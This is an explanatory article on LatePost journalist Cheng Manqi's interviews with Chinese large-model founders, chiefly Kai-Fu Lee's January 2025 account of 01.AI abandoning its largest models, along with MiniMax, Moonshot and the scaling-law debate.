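# Cheng Manqi's LatePost interviews with Chinese large-model founders

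## Cheng Manqi, LatePost and China's large-model companies

Cheng Manqi (程曼祺) is a journalist who reports on artificial intelligence for LatePost (晚点), a Chinese business and technology news outlet that publishes mainly on WeChat, China's dominant messaging app. Cheng also hosts episodes of the outlet's podcast, LateTalk (晚点聊). Cheng interviews founders at length in question-and-answer form, including Kai-Fu Lee, whose company 01.AI builds "large models", the usual Chinese term for AI models that learn from broad data, such as those behind chatbots. In these interviews, founders commit to revenue targets, technical bets and predictions about their rivals, which readers can later compare with what happened.

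### The companies and their vocabulary

Chinese companies rushed to launch large models in 2023, after OpenAI's ChatGPT showed what the technology could do. The Chinese press calls this the hundred-model war (百模大战). *The Madness of High-Flyer* (Yu Lili 于丽丽, 2023) reports that by May of that year some start-ups were already changing direction or retreating as big companies came in. Yu put the cost of entry at 50 million yuan, plus roughly 10 million for each training run. But a question in the same interview is based on the assumption that entry costs at least $300 million, about forty times as much, so neither figure is very reliable.

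Yu reported that training a large model from scratch was commonly believed to take at least 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. Yu also cited a count by Caijing Eleven, another Chinese outlet, that found no more than five companies in China with over 10,000 such processors. If both were right, very few of the hundred competitors had enough chips to train a large model from scratch.

Six start-ups from this period matter most here:

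- Kai-Fu Lee, who had set up the investment firm Innovation Works in 2009, founded 01.AI (零一万物) in Beijing in 2023.
- Moonshot AI (月之暗面), also from 2023, makes the chatbot Kimi under its co-founder Yang Zhilin and has Alibaba and Tencent among its investors, according to ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*.
- Wang Xiaochuan, who earlier ran the search company Sogou, founded Baichuan (百川智能).
- Zhipu (智谱) grew out of Tsinghua University and was already at work before the 2023 rush.
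- MiniMax, Yan Junjie's company, also predates 2023.
- DeepSeek (深度求索) is the research company that Liang Wenfeng's quantitative investment fund, High-Flyer, launched in May 2023.

Journalists and founders group these companies in different ways. ChinaTalk placed Moonshot among four new "AI tigers". Lee also spoke of four major start-ups when he talked to LatePost in January 2025, but according to a note in the text, his count leaves out Zhipu and MiniMax because they are older. A founder's claim to be first in the group therefore depends on which companies are included.

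01.AI gave up on the largest models in 2024. But in July 2026 *对话叶奇意*, a piece in 钛媒体 by the podcast 硅谷101 ("Silicon Valley 101"), reported that Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 had come close to the best closed American models on some benchmarks and passed a few of them. People were calling this the "Kimi Moment", a reference to the stir DeepSeek caused at the start of 2025.

A few technical terms come up in nearly every conversation with these founders. Pre-training is the first and usually most expensive stage of building a large model, in which it learns from a vast body of data. Companies spend heavily on it because of the scaling law, the observation that models improve predictably as computing power, data and model size grow. Some founders expect scaling to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work that people can do. Others settle for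 smaller models and rely on a teacher model, a large and expensive model that labels or generates training data for cheaper ones. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run because its parameters, the numbers it has learned, are published. The 2024 price war began in May, when Chinese companies started repeatedly cutting what they charged for access to their models.

### LatePost and its podcast

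Huang Junjie, LatePost's chief editor, described the outlet in *Telum Talks To... Huang Junjie, Chief Editor / Partner, LatePost*, an interview published by Telum Media, which runs a database of journalists. *Caijing*, a business magazine, holds a minority stake in LatePost. The outlet began with exclusives and in-depth reports on China's big technology companies, and was expanding into other sectors at the time of the interview. Huang said the newsroom had 14 reporters and editors, with several experienced journalists about to join and plans for separate desks. That figure is from an unspecified earlier year, because the interview is undated and Huang mentioned only that a sister account for daily news had started "in August".

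Huang came from business and technology journalism. According to Telum Media's *LatePost appoints new Chief Editor (Beijing)*, he had been chief writer at *CBN Weekly*, a founding member of the technology site ifanr and a co-founder of the news site Qdaily.

WeChat displays page views on every article, but Huang said that his team judges a story's quality for itself, regardless of that number. He did consider WeChat's count more meaningful than a website's, because most readers arrive through links shared by friends, and people share what they think is valuable. He complained that WeChat limits how many items an account can publish in a day and that it is hard to make money there. The portal NetEase (网易) now also carries LatePost's interviews in Chinese, and the financial news site Wallstreetcn has reposted at least one.

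The podcast began with a broad range of subjects. Telum Media's *LatePost rolls out LateTalk* lists the internet industry, business profiles, technology and consumption, and names Honghao Gao as a co-host. Much of the programme has since been about AI. Rephonic's *晚点聊 LateTalk*, a directory entry that runs to early March 2026, counts 153 episodes in five years. The latest covered upheaval in Alibaba's Qwen model team, a robotics company, a marketplace for AI agents and the year in AI. One listener in Singapore gave the show three stars and asked whether it could cover other subjects.

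LateTalk is one of many Chinese podcasts that discuss AI. 复旦大学信息与传播研究中心, a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, searched the podcast platform Xiaoyuzhou (小宇宙) with 16 AI keywords and found 1,625 closely related episodes. Releases clustered around events such as the arrival of ChatGPT and DeepSeek's open release. The centre values these programmes because engineers, founders and investors explain their own work on them, almost as it happens. It also warns that podcasts reach a narrow audience of young city-dwellers and intellectuals. On Xiaoyuzhou, 74% of listeners live in China's larger cities.

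### Cheng's questions

Cheng was probably on this beat by the spring of 2024. Wallstreetcn's *In conversation with Kai-Fu Lee* (2025), an interview that carries Cheng's byline, refers several times to a LatePost conversation with Lee the previous May. One question begins "Last time we talked." The "we" could mean the outlet, but the questioner also uses the first person singular when mentioning having once collected Lee's views on what good AI would be.

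Cheng relied mainly on that earlier conversation in the later one. LatePost spoke to Lee the day after news broke of changes at his company, and Cheng reminded him of the ambitions he had described in May, including the hope of building the Microsoft of the AGI era, and asked whether the dream was dead. When Lee said a decision had been made "quite early", Cheng asked exactly when. When Lee saw no chance that China's large-model start-ups would fail completely, Cheng asked a question that was harder to dismiss. He granted that the companies might well survive, but asked whether they would become giants or whether the existing giants would take most of the gains.

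Cheng also brings outside reporting into the interviews. In the Lee interview, Cheng names three senior people who had left 01.AI in 2024 and presents two competing explanations, gathered from others, of why Alibaba would want to work with the company. The introduction includes the pointed detail that the office building where Lee had founded 01.AI was about to fill with large-model researchers from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

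By September 2026, Cheng's interview subjects had broadened from model builders to people who make products with the models. 网易's *对话动念引线梁琛奇* (2026), again under Cheng's byline, is a conversation with Liang Chenqi, a former ByteDance product manager who had left to found an AI entertainment company that had raised tens of millions of dollars over two rounds. Near the top, Cheng quotes an outside view that this is one more company with a lot of money and no decisive product, then reports Liang's concession that nobody in AI entertainment, including his own team, has found the answer yet. Cheng then gives Liang a good deal of room, laying out his main hypotheses as he would put them himself. Many of the early questions are biographical, such as why he chose the video app Douyin over a better-resourced sister product in 2018 and why he didn't stay at ByteDance.

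A long interview records very well what a founder believed, or wanted others to believe, on a certain day. Its weakness is that the interviewer can test those beliefs only with the facts available, and a founder with no earlier interview to compare against is harder to challenge than Lee was.

When several leaders of the Qwen team left Alibaba in March 2026, Cheng hosted a LateTalk episode of under 20 minutes that covered two days of events, corrected unsupported claims that were circulating and traced the team's reorganisations back to 2023. According to the episode notes on Rephonic, most of the information came from front-line researchers, and the view of Alibaba's management would only become clear later.

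### Who asked the question

LatePost's transcripts mark each question with the outlet's name, 晚点, and name the interviewer only in the byline, so readers who see an extract without it can easily credit the wrong person. LatePost's conversation with Chen Mian, who founded the AI design company Evoken, is much like Cheng's interviews in that it opens on the controversy around the company and keeps returning to what critics say. But 网易's *对话 Liblib 陈冕* (2026) credits the text to Dong Hui (董慧) and the interview to Dong and a colleague named as Xiao Wan (小晚). At one point they tell Chen that they have asked around and that many people misunderstand his pricing, which is very close to how Cheng handled Lee on Alibaba's motives. Some of what looks like Cheng's personal technique is probably LatePost's house style.

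The founder interviews English readers are most likely to have seen come from outlets other than LatePost. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, published a translated interview with Moonshot's Yang Zhilin. Overseas Unicorn published the original on its account on 21 February 2024, and ChinaTalk names the interviewers as Tianyi, Penny and Guangmi.

暗涌Waves, another Chinese business outlet, published the two widely read interviews with DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng in May 2023 and July 2024. Yu wrote both and Liu Jing (刘旌) edited them. The 2023 interview was Liang's first public interview in more than a decade in business.

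The Fudan centre's footnotes cite podcast conversations with Yang and with Baichuan's Wang Xiaochuan by episode number and title, but don't name the show. The footnotes alone are not enough to attribute either conversation to LateTalk, so both attributions remain uncertain.

### Reading LatePost in English

LatePost publishes in Chinese. English-language trade sites such as TechNode and Pandaily report its scoops, usually a few facts at a time and without the surrounding conversation. Full interviews reach English readers mostly as machine-translated reposts, and the text can change in the process, as it did with the Lee interview.

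Wallstreetcn's English version of the interview translates names inconsistently. LatePost's Chinese name, 晚点, can mean "behind schedule" or "a bit later", and the version switches between "Late Night", "Late Point" and "Later" when labelling the outlet's questions. A reader could reasonably think that three publications took part. 01.AI, whose Chinese name joins "zero one" to a word for all things, appears as "Zero One Technology", "Zero One Infinity" and "Zero One Everything". A few of Kai-Fu Lee's answers are attributed to "Li Kaifu".

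Idioms are translated word for word. Cheng asks Lee whether he has chosen to "hug the big leg", which means attaching oneself to a powerful patron. "Big factories" are large technology companies, "cards" are the processors on which models train, and "my -1" means the people who report directly to Lee. A reader can work out most of these, but "long board", which means a company's outstanding strength, is harder to guess, and an exchange about whether DeepSeek has one makes little sense without knowing the term.

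The repost is most misleading at the top of the page, where most people stop reading. According to its headline, the 01.AI teams moving to Alibaba "will no longer pursue AGI". LatePost's original title, given at the end of the repost, doesn't mention AGI; it quotes Lee on how quickly the hard questions about making money had arrived. When Cheng asked him directly about AGI, Lee gave a much more evasive answer than the headline suggests. An automatic summary below the headline also says that most of 01.AI's team is joining Alibaba, but the article says this only of the staff who train models and run the computing infrastructure. Both changes make the retreat look larger than the one Lee described.

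Edited translations avoid much of this. ChinaTalk links to the original of the Yang interview, explains that Moonshot's Chinese name means "dark side of the moon" and keeps the Chinese beside at least one difficult phrase. Cosmia Nebula, who translated the Liang interviews, notes in brackets that a line High-Flyer attributed to the film director François Truffaut could not be confirmed, though 暗涌Waves still appears in the dialogue as "DarkWaves". The English text of Cheng's interview with Lee had no such editor. Its dates, sums and sequence of decisions are reasonably safe to use, but an argument that depends on Lee's exact wording needs the Chinese text.

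## Kai-Fu Lee on giving up the largest models, January 2025

In the first week of 2025, rumours spread that 01.AI had run short of money, stopped training models and was selling itself to Alibaba. Kai-Fu Lee responded in a round of interviews. He spoke to 36Kr, a Chinese technology news outlet, on 7 January, according to KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI's pivot*. Cheng's interview for LatePost appeared within days. When she asked whether he felt exhausted, Lee said he felt a need to clarify, "which is why we have this interview".

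Lee said, in Wallstreetcn's translation, that 01.AI and Alibaba Cloud had set up a joint laboratory for industry models. Most of the 01.AI staff who trained models or ran the computing infrastructure would move there and become Alibaba employees. 01.AI would keep small teams for both jobs and continue pre-training models of moderate size. Lee denied looking for a buyer but said a company owes it to its investors to consider a sale if that is the best outcome. Alibaba was already an investor in 01.AI. He wouldn't say whether Alibaba had paid for anything beyond the salaries of the staff it hired, but he said it had not bought 01.AI's assets. So the rumours were wrong about the legal form of the deal but fairly close on its substance, since most of the people who could build a very large model were leaving.

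### What Lee had said in May 2024

Eight months earlier, Lee was still promising bigger models. In mid-May 2024, 01.AI launched Yi-Large, its biggest model to date. *Artificial intelligence firm claims advances in sight* (Cheng Yu, *China Daily*, 2024) reported Lee saying on 13 May that 01.AI was already training its next model, Yi-X-Large, and that he expected it to challenge GPT-5, which OpenAI had yet to release. In Pandaily's *01.AI Releases A Trillion Parameter Closed-Source Large Model ‘Yi-Large’*, Lee called AGI his dream of more than 40 years and said he had written as much in his doctoral application. KrASIA reported that Huang Wenhao, who ran model training at 01.AI, described the scaling law as a guiding principle on the way to AGI.

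The company had some reason for confidence. According to a Chinese report of a press session Lee held the following week, Yi-Large ranked seventh of 44 models on Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two answers without knowing which models produced them.

LatePost interviewed Lee that same month, and Cheng brought up several of his remarks when questioning him in January. He had said he wanted 01.AI to be a trillion-dollar company. He had counted its own infrastructure team and its inference engine, the software that runs a finished model, among its main advantages because they cut costs. He and LatePost had also discussed the plan for Yi-X-Large.

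Lee told Cheng in January 2025 that 01.AI had dropped Yi-X-Large "between May and June", at most seven weeks after he had said it would compete with GPT-5. He explained that Yi-Large was neither fast nor cheap, and that the company had to choose between spending more on an even larger model and building a business that could make money. It chose the business and focused on Yi-Lightning, which it released in October 2024. Lee said this model ran several times faster than Yi-Large and cost a thirtieth as much to use as OpenAI's GPT-4o.

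Yi-Lightning is a "mixture of experts", a model divided into many parts, and it is cheaper to run because only a few of them are used for any given piece of text. Lee mentioned this design as part of the new direction. But *China Daily* had described Yi-X-Large as a mixture of experts too, so 01.AI gave up the size rather than the design.

### Why Lee stopped chasing size

Lee told Cheng that he gave up the largest models because only large companies could keep building them, the scaling law was slowing down, and investors had begun to ask about revenue much sooner than anyone expected.

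Lee said he realised in May 2024 that applications would need cheap, fast models, but that the scaling law "clearly entered diminishing returns" only by September and October. 01.AI had dropped Yi-X-Large months before that, so the slowdown may have confirmed the decision but can't have caused it. Lee's worry about money was older than Yi-Large itself. Hetzner (2024) reported in *Fortune* that Lee warned a Hong Kong audience in March 2024 of a coming "reckoning" for AI companies that failed to turn a profit. That warning makes his talk in May of challenging GPT-5 look more like launch publicity than a settled plan.

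The argument about money is that Chinese start-ups have limited access to advanced chips and raise far less than their American counterparts. A start-up that spends $500 million a year will face hard questions from investors even if it has raised more than $1 billion. ByteDance, meanwhile, was reportedly planning to spend $7 billion on large models in 2025, which LatePost said was more than the combined funding of all the leading Chinese model start-ups. Lee said that companies from the previous wave of AI, such as the image-recognition firm SenseTime, had six to eight years before they had to show accounts fit for a stock-market listing. Large-model companies burned money faster, so investors raised the same question after two years.

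Lee said that running 5,000 to 10,000 chips to train huge models would cost $200–300 million a year, and that a company whose losses are five, ten or twenty times its revenue cannot justify them to its investors. 01.AI's revenue in 2024 was just over 100 million yuan, or about $14 million, so the chips alone would have cost roughly 15 to 22 times what the company earned. If 5,000 chips cost $200 million a year and 10,000 cost $300 million, each chip costs $30,000 to $40,000 a year, and all of 01.AI's revenue would have paid for about 350 to 450 of them. Lee forecast that revenue would grow several times over in 2025, but if it tripled, the chips would still have cost five to seven times as much as the company earned. These figures make his conclusion hard to avoid, unless investors were prepared to wait.

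The case for a slowing scaling law is much looser. In Lee's illustration, going from one chip to ten gives the value of 9.5 chips, but going from 100,000 to a million may give the value of only 300,000. The nine extra chips in the first example add the value of 8.5. If the first 100,000 chips in the second count at full value, the 900,000 extra ones would add the value of 200,000, or about 22 for every hundred bought.

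These are round, illustrative numbers, and Lee didn't say what "value" measures. The first pair sounds like the efficiency lost when engineers wire chips together, and the second like the falling commercial return on a better model. Neither shows that the scaling law is failing, because the law always implied that each further improvement of the same size would take a multiple of the computing power. To show a slowdown, Lee would have needed evidence that models were improving less than the law predicted. The closest he came was a point he credited to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that the internet's stock of text is running out like a fossil fuel while computing power keeps growing.

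### Teacher models

A start-up that can't afford the largest models can still use someone else's to train smaller ones. Lee planned for 01.AI to use the joint laboratory's large models as teachers for its own small models.

Lee said the teacher model's labels make the smaller model's later training more effective. A model like Yi-Lightning stops improving after it has seen a certain amount of text. Synthetic data from the teacher can help it improve further, although it can't fully replace real text. The smaller model then goes on sale because it is cheap enough for ordinary applications.

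Lee argued that the American laboratories already worked this way. He believed that Anthropic was keeping its largest model, Opus, in-house to train the mid-sized Sonnet, because Opus was too slow and expensive to sell widely and rivals would use it to train their own models. LatePost noted in the text that Anthropic had released Opus in the Claude 3 series and had held it back only from Claude 3.5. Anthropic began selling a new Opus in May 2025, so if it had been withholding its largest model, it did so only temporarily.

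His guess about OpenAI has held up better. Lee said that the company had built a successor to GPT-4, which it might call GPT-5 or 4.5, and that the gain didn't justify the cost and delay. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 the next month. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses figures that OpenAI later published. It notes that GPT-4.5 was about as strong after pre-training as GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, while GPT-5.2 was close to the original GPT-4. OpenAI evidently built a better model in early 2025 and then kept selling models with weaker pre-training, as one would expect if the larger one cost too much to run.

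Cheng pointed out the weakness in the comparison, which is that Anthropic and OpenAI both train their own teacher models. Lee agreed that 01.AI could not, and said that big companies would have to do it. He argued that nobody rebuilds Android before writing a great mobile app. The analogy leaves out the risk that the company that owns the teacher model will sell small models too. Cheng asked why 01.AI should train any models at all when it could use Alibaba's full range. Lee replied that no open model could yet replace Yi-Lightning at its price, and that 01.AI would make "pragmatic choices" if one ever did.

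### How Cheng pressed him

In this interview, Cheng usually responds to a general statement by asking for specifics. When Lee said that pre-training would split in two, with one branch chasing AGI at enormous expense, Cheng asked whether 01.AI had therefore given up on AGI. Lee answered that looking up at the stars takes nearly unlimited ammunition, and that his priority was to get it. Cheng pressed for a date and got it, along with the name of the abandoned model. Cheng also asked whether 01.AI could still claim cheap infrastructure as an advantage when most of the infrastructure team was leaving. Lee pointed to the small team that remained and the technology he hoped to get from the joint laboratory.

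One of Cheng's two counterexamples was o1, OpenAI's 2024 model, which uses more computing power per answer because it works through problems in steps. Cheng suggested that if extra thinking time improves results, it might open a second curve for the scaling law, even though Lee said the first was exhausted. Lee thought o1 supported his side because speed matters more when a model takes many steps. A user barely notices whether one step takes one second or five, but twenty steps would take 20 seconds or 100.

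The other counterexample was DeepSeek. Lee had said that no Chinese company was far enough ahead in models to put off the question of revenue, and Cheng asked whether DeepSeek was an exception. Lee praised the company, called its strengths similar to 01.AI's and said he wanted to "observe further". Later that month, DeepSeek released R1, the reasoning model that made it famous worldwide.

Lee at first ruled out the complete failure of Chinese model start-ups only because they were clever and well funded. He had to give a fuller argument when Cheng redefined failure as the existing giants taking most of the gains. He said this would mean that "AI-first" applications, those that could not exist without a large model, were less disruptive than people imagined. On the mobile internet, he pointed out, Google and Baidu had kept search, but transport, payments and short video had opened up to newcomers.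 His reasoning depends on the premise that AI is more disruptive than the mobile internet, which Cheng didn't pursue.

Cheng left some other points unchallenged. Nobody in the interview mentions that Lee was publicly promoting Yi-X-Large within weeks of cancelling it, and Cheng dropped the subject when Lee refused to discuss the terms with Alibaba. Cheng also didn't follow up on where the money came from when Lee claimed to have passed 100 million yuan in revenue, but did ask whether selling to so many industries would trap 01.AI in the custom projects and late deliveries that had hurt earlier AI companies.

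### AGI and safety

None of Cheng's questions concerned dangerous AI, alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend) or regulation. Chip limits came up only as a business constraint. The closest Cheng came to these subjects was a question near the end. Cheng recalled collecting Lee's views on "Good AI" some time before, when Lee had called work a curse left over from the Industrial Revolution and hoped for a "Super Agent" to free people from drudgery. Cheng asked how Lee would spend his time if such an agent existed. Lee said he would keep doing the work he loved as long as AI hadn't replaced it, and would see more of the people he loved. They did not discuss who would control the agent or what might go wrong with it.

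Little can be concluded from this. Lee was trying to reassure customers, staff and investors the day after the news broke, and Cheng was trying to establish the facts of a takeover story. Lee had little reason to bring up catastrophe, and Cheng had more urgent questions to ask. The mention of "Good AI" shows that Cheng had asked Lee broader questions on another occasion.

Lee still expected AGI when he gave up the race. A month earlier, *AGI Likely to Occur in Seven Years, Says 01.Ai Founder Lee* (Sun, 2024) had reported his forecast. Since then, his public remarks on AI and people have mostly been about work and relationships. In Beijing Daily's *When AI Is Smarter Than Humans, What Can Humans Still Do?* (2026), he expected AI to have the advantage in every field that involves data, leaving intuition and emotional connection as the human strengths.

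### Did scaling slow down?

OpenAI provided much better evidence on the scaling law in November 2026, when it published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain et al., 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluator METR, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026. After that it fell by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

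Lee was speaking in the middle of the slow stretch, and he described it correctly, at least for OpenAI, but the limit he saw was not permanent. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up its pre-training for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power at once. If that is right, the slowdown in Lee's evidence came partly from one company's engineering trouble. The data also have weaknesses. OpenAI measured the loss on a small sample of its own code, and Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

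Pretraining loss also doesn't measure a large part of recent progress. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The curve also falls over time, but Kaplan stressed that loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trial and error to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability.

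Cheng was therefore right to ask about o1. Pre-training was stalling at OpenAI, but the field as a whole was speeding up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and credited reasoning models. On Epoch AI's own index, the best score began to rise almost twice as fast from April 2024, just before Lee cancelled Yi-X-Large.

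### What became of 01.AI

The condition Lee had set for abandoning his own models was met within ten weeks. Zhang (2025) reported in *AI Unicorn 01.AI Launches WanZhi Large Model Platform to Drive DeepSeek Adoption* that 01.AI launched WanZhi, a platform that helps businesses run DeepSeek's models, on 17 March 2025. According to 01.AI's summary of a Bloomberg interview that week, Lee compared DeepSeek to the core of Windows and his own product to everything that makes the core usable. In a later Bloomberg interview, he said that 01.AI takes the world's best open models and trains them further for its customers. He had promised in January to keep pre-training, but other companies now carry out that expensive first stage.

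In March, Lee refined his forecast: he expected Chinese development of the largest models to narrow to DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance, with DeepSeek gaining fastest. DeepSeek grew out of an investment fund and was not one of the technology giants, so it was already an exception to the claim that only large companies could stay in the race. Moonshot became another with Kimi K3 in 2026, and MiniMax and Zhipu went public while still building their own models.

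In a later interview on NetEase (网易), Lee gave another reason for not competing at the frontier. He compared frontier research to landing on the Moon, which is far easier to repeat once somebody has shown that it can be done, even without the details. He estimated that China trailed the leading American models by about six months on average, with a gap of three months when DeepSeek released R1 and perhaps twelve after Google's Gemini pulled ahead.

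Lee's commercial forecasts are harder to assess. 01.AI is private, so outsiders have no audited accounts to compare with the revenue growth he promised for 2025. He had told Cheng to expect an explosion of consumer applications that year, and in a *People's Daily* interview he called 2025 the first year of the AI-first boom. By February 2026 he was still chief executive but was talking mainly about business customers. *Changjian JIANG in Conversation with Kaifu LEE* (2026), an account of a televised dialogue, gives the new slogan as the "Year Zero" for companies putting teams of AI agents to work. His prediction that within three years nobody would call any firm a "large model company" falls due in January 2028.

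## Founders of MiniMax, Moonshot, Baichuan and Zhipu

On 15 January 2025, in the same month that Lee explained why a start-up couldn't afford the largest models, Yan Junjie's company, MiniMax, released one with open weights. The MiniMax-01 series has 456 billion parameters. Lee was looking to applications for the money to survive, but Yan thought Chinese companies were already spending far too much on attracting users to their apps.

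LatePost interviewed Yan around this time, and his best-known remarks on the subject probably come from that interview. But KrASIA's *Forget the price wars* (2025), which quotes two of them, credits only "a recent interview". Turing Post's profile of MiniMax (2026) also mostly leaves out the interviewer. Cheng may have conducted the interview, but no byline confirms it.

### Yan Junjie on users

Yan said the Chinese AI industry had spent two years under a "massive misconception", the belief that a model improves faster when it has more users. The belief comes from the mobile internet, where a video app learns from what each person watches or skips, so the app with the most users makes the best recommendations and attracts still more users. If large models worked the same way, it would make sense to buy users early at almost any price.

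According to KrASIA, China's ten biggest large-model apps had run more than 6.25 million advertisements since Moonshot began spending heavily, at an estimated cost of 1.5 billion yuan (about $210 million). That is about seven times MiniMax's 2024 revenue. It would also have paid for more than 35 training runs at the $5.6 million the article gives for DeepSeek's V3, although that figure excludes the research and failed experiments behind the model.

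Yan objected that the loop breaks where usage is supposed to improve the product. Skipping a video gives the app useful information, but someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe is mostly repeating a request the model has seen many times, and seldom marks the answer right or wrong. According to Turing Post, Yan also argued that too many users can slow a company's research. That is easy to believe of a company short of chips, since processors serving free users can't also be training the next model.

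Turing Post quotes Yan as saying that MiniMax optimises for what its models can do rather than for monthly active users. A better model improves every application built on it, while an application can become popular without improving the model.

Yan has not been entirely consistent about this. Turing Post also quotes him saying that consumer applications produce the "diverse, messy, creative data" that general intelligence needs, while business customers push a model towards narrow, predictable tasks. The two positions are compatible if the variety of data matters and the volume doesn't, so that a model learns a good deal from its first million users and very little from the next fifty million. But that would mean users do improve the model up to a point, which Yan would have to specify.

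MiniMax could also comfortably play down user numbers, since Talkie, its app for chatting with invented characters, reportedly had 29.77 million monthly users in December 2024. The company also kept publishing big totals. When Global Times, a Beijing newspaper, interviewed Yan, it cited a cumulative 212 million individual users in more than 200 countries and regions. A cumulative total can only go up, so it is an even weaker measure than the monthly count he dismissed.

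The best evidence for Yan's view comes from Moonshot. Its advertising made Kimi familiar in China, but the "Kimi Moment" of July 2026 followed the release of the Kimi K3 model. Caixin Global's *In Profile* (2026) puts K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters, a record for an open-weight model and about six times the size of MiniMax-01. Advertising may still have helped indirectly by persuading investors to fund the research.

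### Open from the first day

In his other much-quoted remark, Yan said that if he could start again, he would release MiniMax's models openly "on day one". He blamed inexperience, since MiniMax was his first company. Turing Post explains that he had underestimated how much a technical reputation matters in a field where ideas spread quickly, and that he expected competing models to become alike sooner than their developer communities would.

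He compared the choice to the one between iOS and Android. Apple can keep its system closed because it controls the customer relationship, while everyone else needs partners. By this reasoning, a company that isn't clearly in first place has little choice but to open its models. Lee had used Android that same month to argue that a start-up needn't build its own foundation, whereas Yan wanted to supply that foundation.

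"Day one" is probably an exaggeration. MiniMax registered in December 2021, and its early mixture-of-experts models were unstable to train and cost too much to run. The team scrapped the work and restarted it several times before it had something usable in late 2023. If MiniMax had published everything from the start, it would have spent two years publishing failed work. That might have brought useful criticism, but it would hardly have built the "technology brand" that Yan told his interviewer he wanted.

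MiniMax's first open release was only partial. The company published the trained parameters and a 68-page technical paper but kept its training infrastructure and products proprietary. Yan was announcing this release when he said he regretted the delay, so the statement was also good publicity.

### What investors paid for

Lee had argued that a start-up losing five, ten or twenty times its revenue couldn't justify itself to investors. MiniMax soon tested that argument when it listed in Hong Kong on 9 January 2026, a day after Zhipu. MiniMax's shares more than doubled on the first day.

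China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026) gives the company's revenue as 24 million yuan in 2023, 208 million in 2024 and 539 million in 2025. MiniMax's 2024 revenue was only about twice 01.AI's, so revenue alone doesn't explain why MiniMax kept building large models and 01.AI stopped.

The newspaper reports a 2025 net loss of 12.76 billion yuan, almost 24 times revenue and worse than anything in Lee's examples. The adjusted loss was 1.92 billion yuan, or about 3.6 times revenue, which is below his range. The adjusted loss is the better guide to what MiniMax was spending because it excludes changes in the "fair value" of financial liabilities. In a start-up, these liabilities are usually shares with special rights that investors bought before the listing. When the company becomes more valuable, so do the shares, and the accounts record the increase as a loss even though the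 company has paid nothing out.

By that measure Lee's rule still holds, narrowly. But the rule was supposed to show that a start-up couldn't keep competing, and MiniMax kept competing by finding investors who were willing to wait. In early June 2026 its market value was about $33.6 billion, more than 400 times its revenue for the previous year. At a government briefing in Beijing, China Daily asked Yan when MiniMax might make a profit. He replied that the industry's central problem was still how to speed up development. By then MiniMax had begun preparing a second listing, in mainland China.

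A high share price doesn't show that the business works, and investors' mood about Zhipu changed quickly. About four months after the listing, an article on 网易 reported that Zhipu's shares had risen from an issue price of HK$116.2 to about HK$1,090, which valued the company at more than HK$500 billion, roughly twice as much as MiniMax. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the shares had fallen almost 30% as markets reacted to Kimi K3. Investors evidently agreed with Yan that the model was what mattered, but they also thought that a rival's release could wipe out much of a model's value.

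Another of Yan's bets was to have MiniMax work on text, sound and images together from the beginning. He told Global Times that China was closer to the United States in these "multimodal" systems than in text. He reasoned that OpenAI had less of a head start in them, since it began serious work on text in about 2018 and on multimodal models only in about 2021. Yet investors valued Zhipu more highly than MiniMax, which raises a question about that bet, because Zhipu's strengths were writing code and carrying out long tasks. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, had admitted in January that natively multimodal models, which handle several kinds of input within one system, were still a weak point, and he later promised one within months. But Tang also said that an AI agent must perceive its surroundings to finish long tasks, so he and Yan may have been working toward the same kind of system from different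 starting points.

### Yang Zhilin and long context

No interview with Yang Zhilin can be confidently attributed to Cheng. According to ChinaTalk's summary of Yang's 2024 conversation with Overseas Unicorn, he wanted Moonshot to combine OpenAI's technical idealism with ByteDance's approach to business.

Yang's main technical bet was on long context. A model's context is the text it can use at one time, including the conversation so far. Kimi launched in October 2023 with a context of 200,000 Chinese characters. *Interviews with Moonshot AI's CEO, Yang Zhilin* highlights his line "Lossless long context is everything" in its introduction to a translated conversation. "Lossless" means that the model can use all of the text rather than a compressed summary.

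Yang thought the lasting value of an AI product would lie in how well it knew its user. The usual way to adapt a model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on chosen examples. Yang expected fine-tuning to disappear in the long run, because a model with enough context could read its whole history with a person and adapt to them without changing its parameters.

This gives users a value that Yan's argument leaves out. In Yang's scheme, the more someone talks to the product, the better it gets for them and the harder it is for them to leave. That alone could justify spending money to acquire users, provided they stay long enough to build up a history. Yan is still right about training, because one person's conversations don't make the model smarter for everyone else.

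The obstacle to longer contexts is the computation they require. In a standard model, every token (a word or a piece of one) is compared with all the others, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples this part of the work. MiniMax-01 mostly used linear attention, a method in which the work grows only in proportion to the length. KrASIA reported that the model could take in four million tokens, 32 times as many as GPT-4o. About an eighth of the design still used the standard method. MiniMax hoped to remove that part and move quickly towards unlimited context, but its next open model, M1, had a lower limit of about one million tokens.

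Yang has more freedom than most founders to pursue such bets. Corporate filings cited by Caixin Global show that he owns about 51.8% of Moonshot's domestic company. As of September 2026, Moonshot was raising money quickly and preparing for its own Hong Kong listing, which would give Yang public shareholders, as Yan and Tang already had.

### Zhipu's letter and Baichuan's turn to medicine

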